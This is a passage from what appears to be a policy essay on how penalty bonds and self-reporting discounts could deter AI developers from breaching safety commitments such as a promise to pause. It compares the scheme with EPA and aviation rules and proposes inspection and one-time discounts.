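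If the penalty for a reported breach also took back whatever the developer gained, as the EPA's rule does, a developer with a large gain would keep quiet. Suppose the early use was worth $200 million. Reporting would cost the developer $349 million, the $149 million charge plus the gain, while silence would cost $150 million. The EPA's rule can draw reports only when the gain is small compared with the expected fine, which may be another reason why the agency hears mostly about minor violations.

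If a breach is worth more than $150 million to the developer, neither changing nor removing the discount for self-reporting can make it unprofitable. Only a larger bond or a better chance of proving the breach can. If that chance were 60%, the expected loss would be $300 million, and a breach worth $200 million would no longer be profitable.

The objection is strongest for the promise to pause. A company that continues past the danger threshold may gain billions, and the harm could be far greater than any bond. Denying the discount for deliberate breaches of this promise would satisfy most people's sense of justice, and American aviation regulators limit similar leniency to inadvertent mistakes. But denying it would also remove the reason to report the breaches the adjudicator most needs to know about.

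It would be better to let a developer that reports its own breach forfeit less money, but be strict about everything else. The developer would have to stop the work on the day it reports, let an inspector confirm that it has stopped, and accept closer inspection for a year or two. A company that crossed the threshold deliberately, planning to report itself and pay the reduced forfeit, would then be unable to use what it had paid for. The discount should also be available only once in, say, three years for the same kind of breach, which is roughly the EPA's rule for repeat violations. A developer would have less reason to report a second breach, but by then the inspector would be checking more closely.
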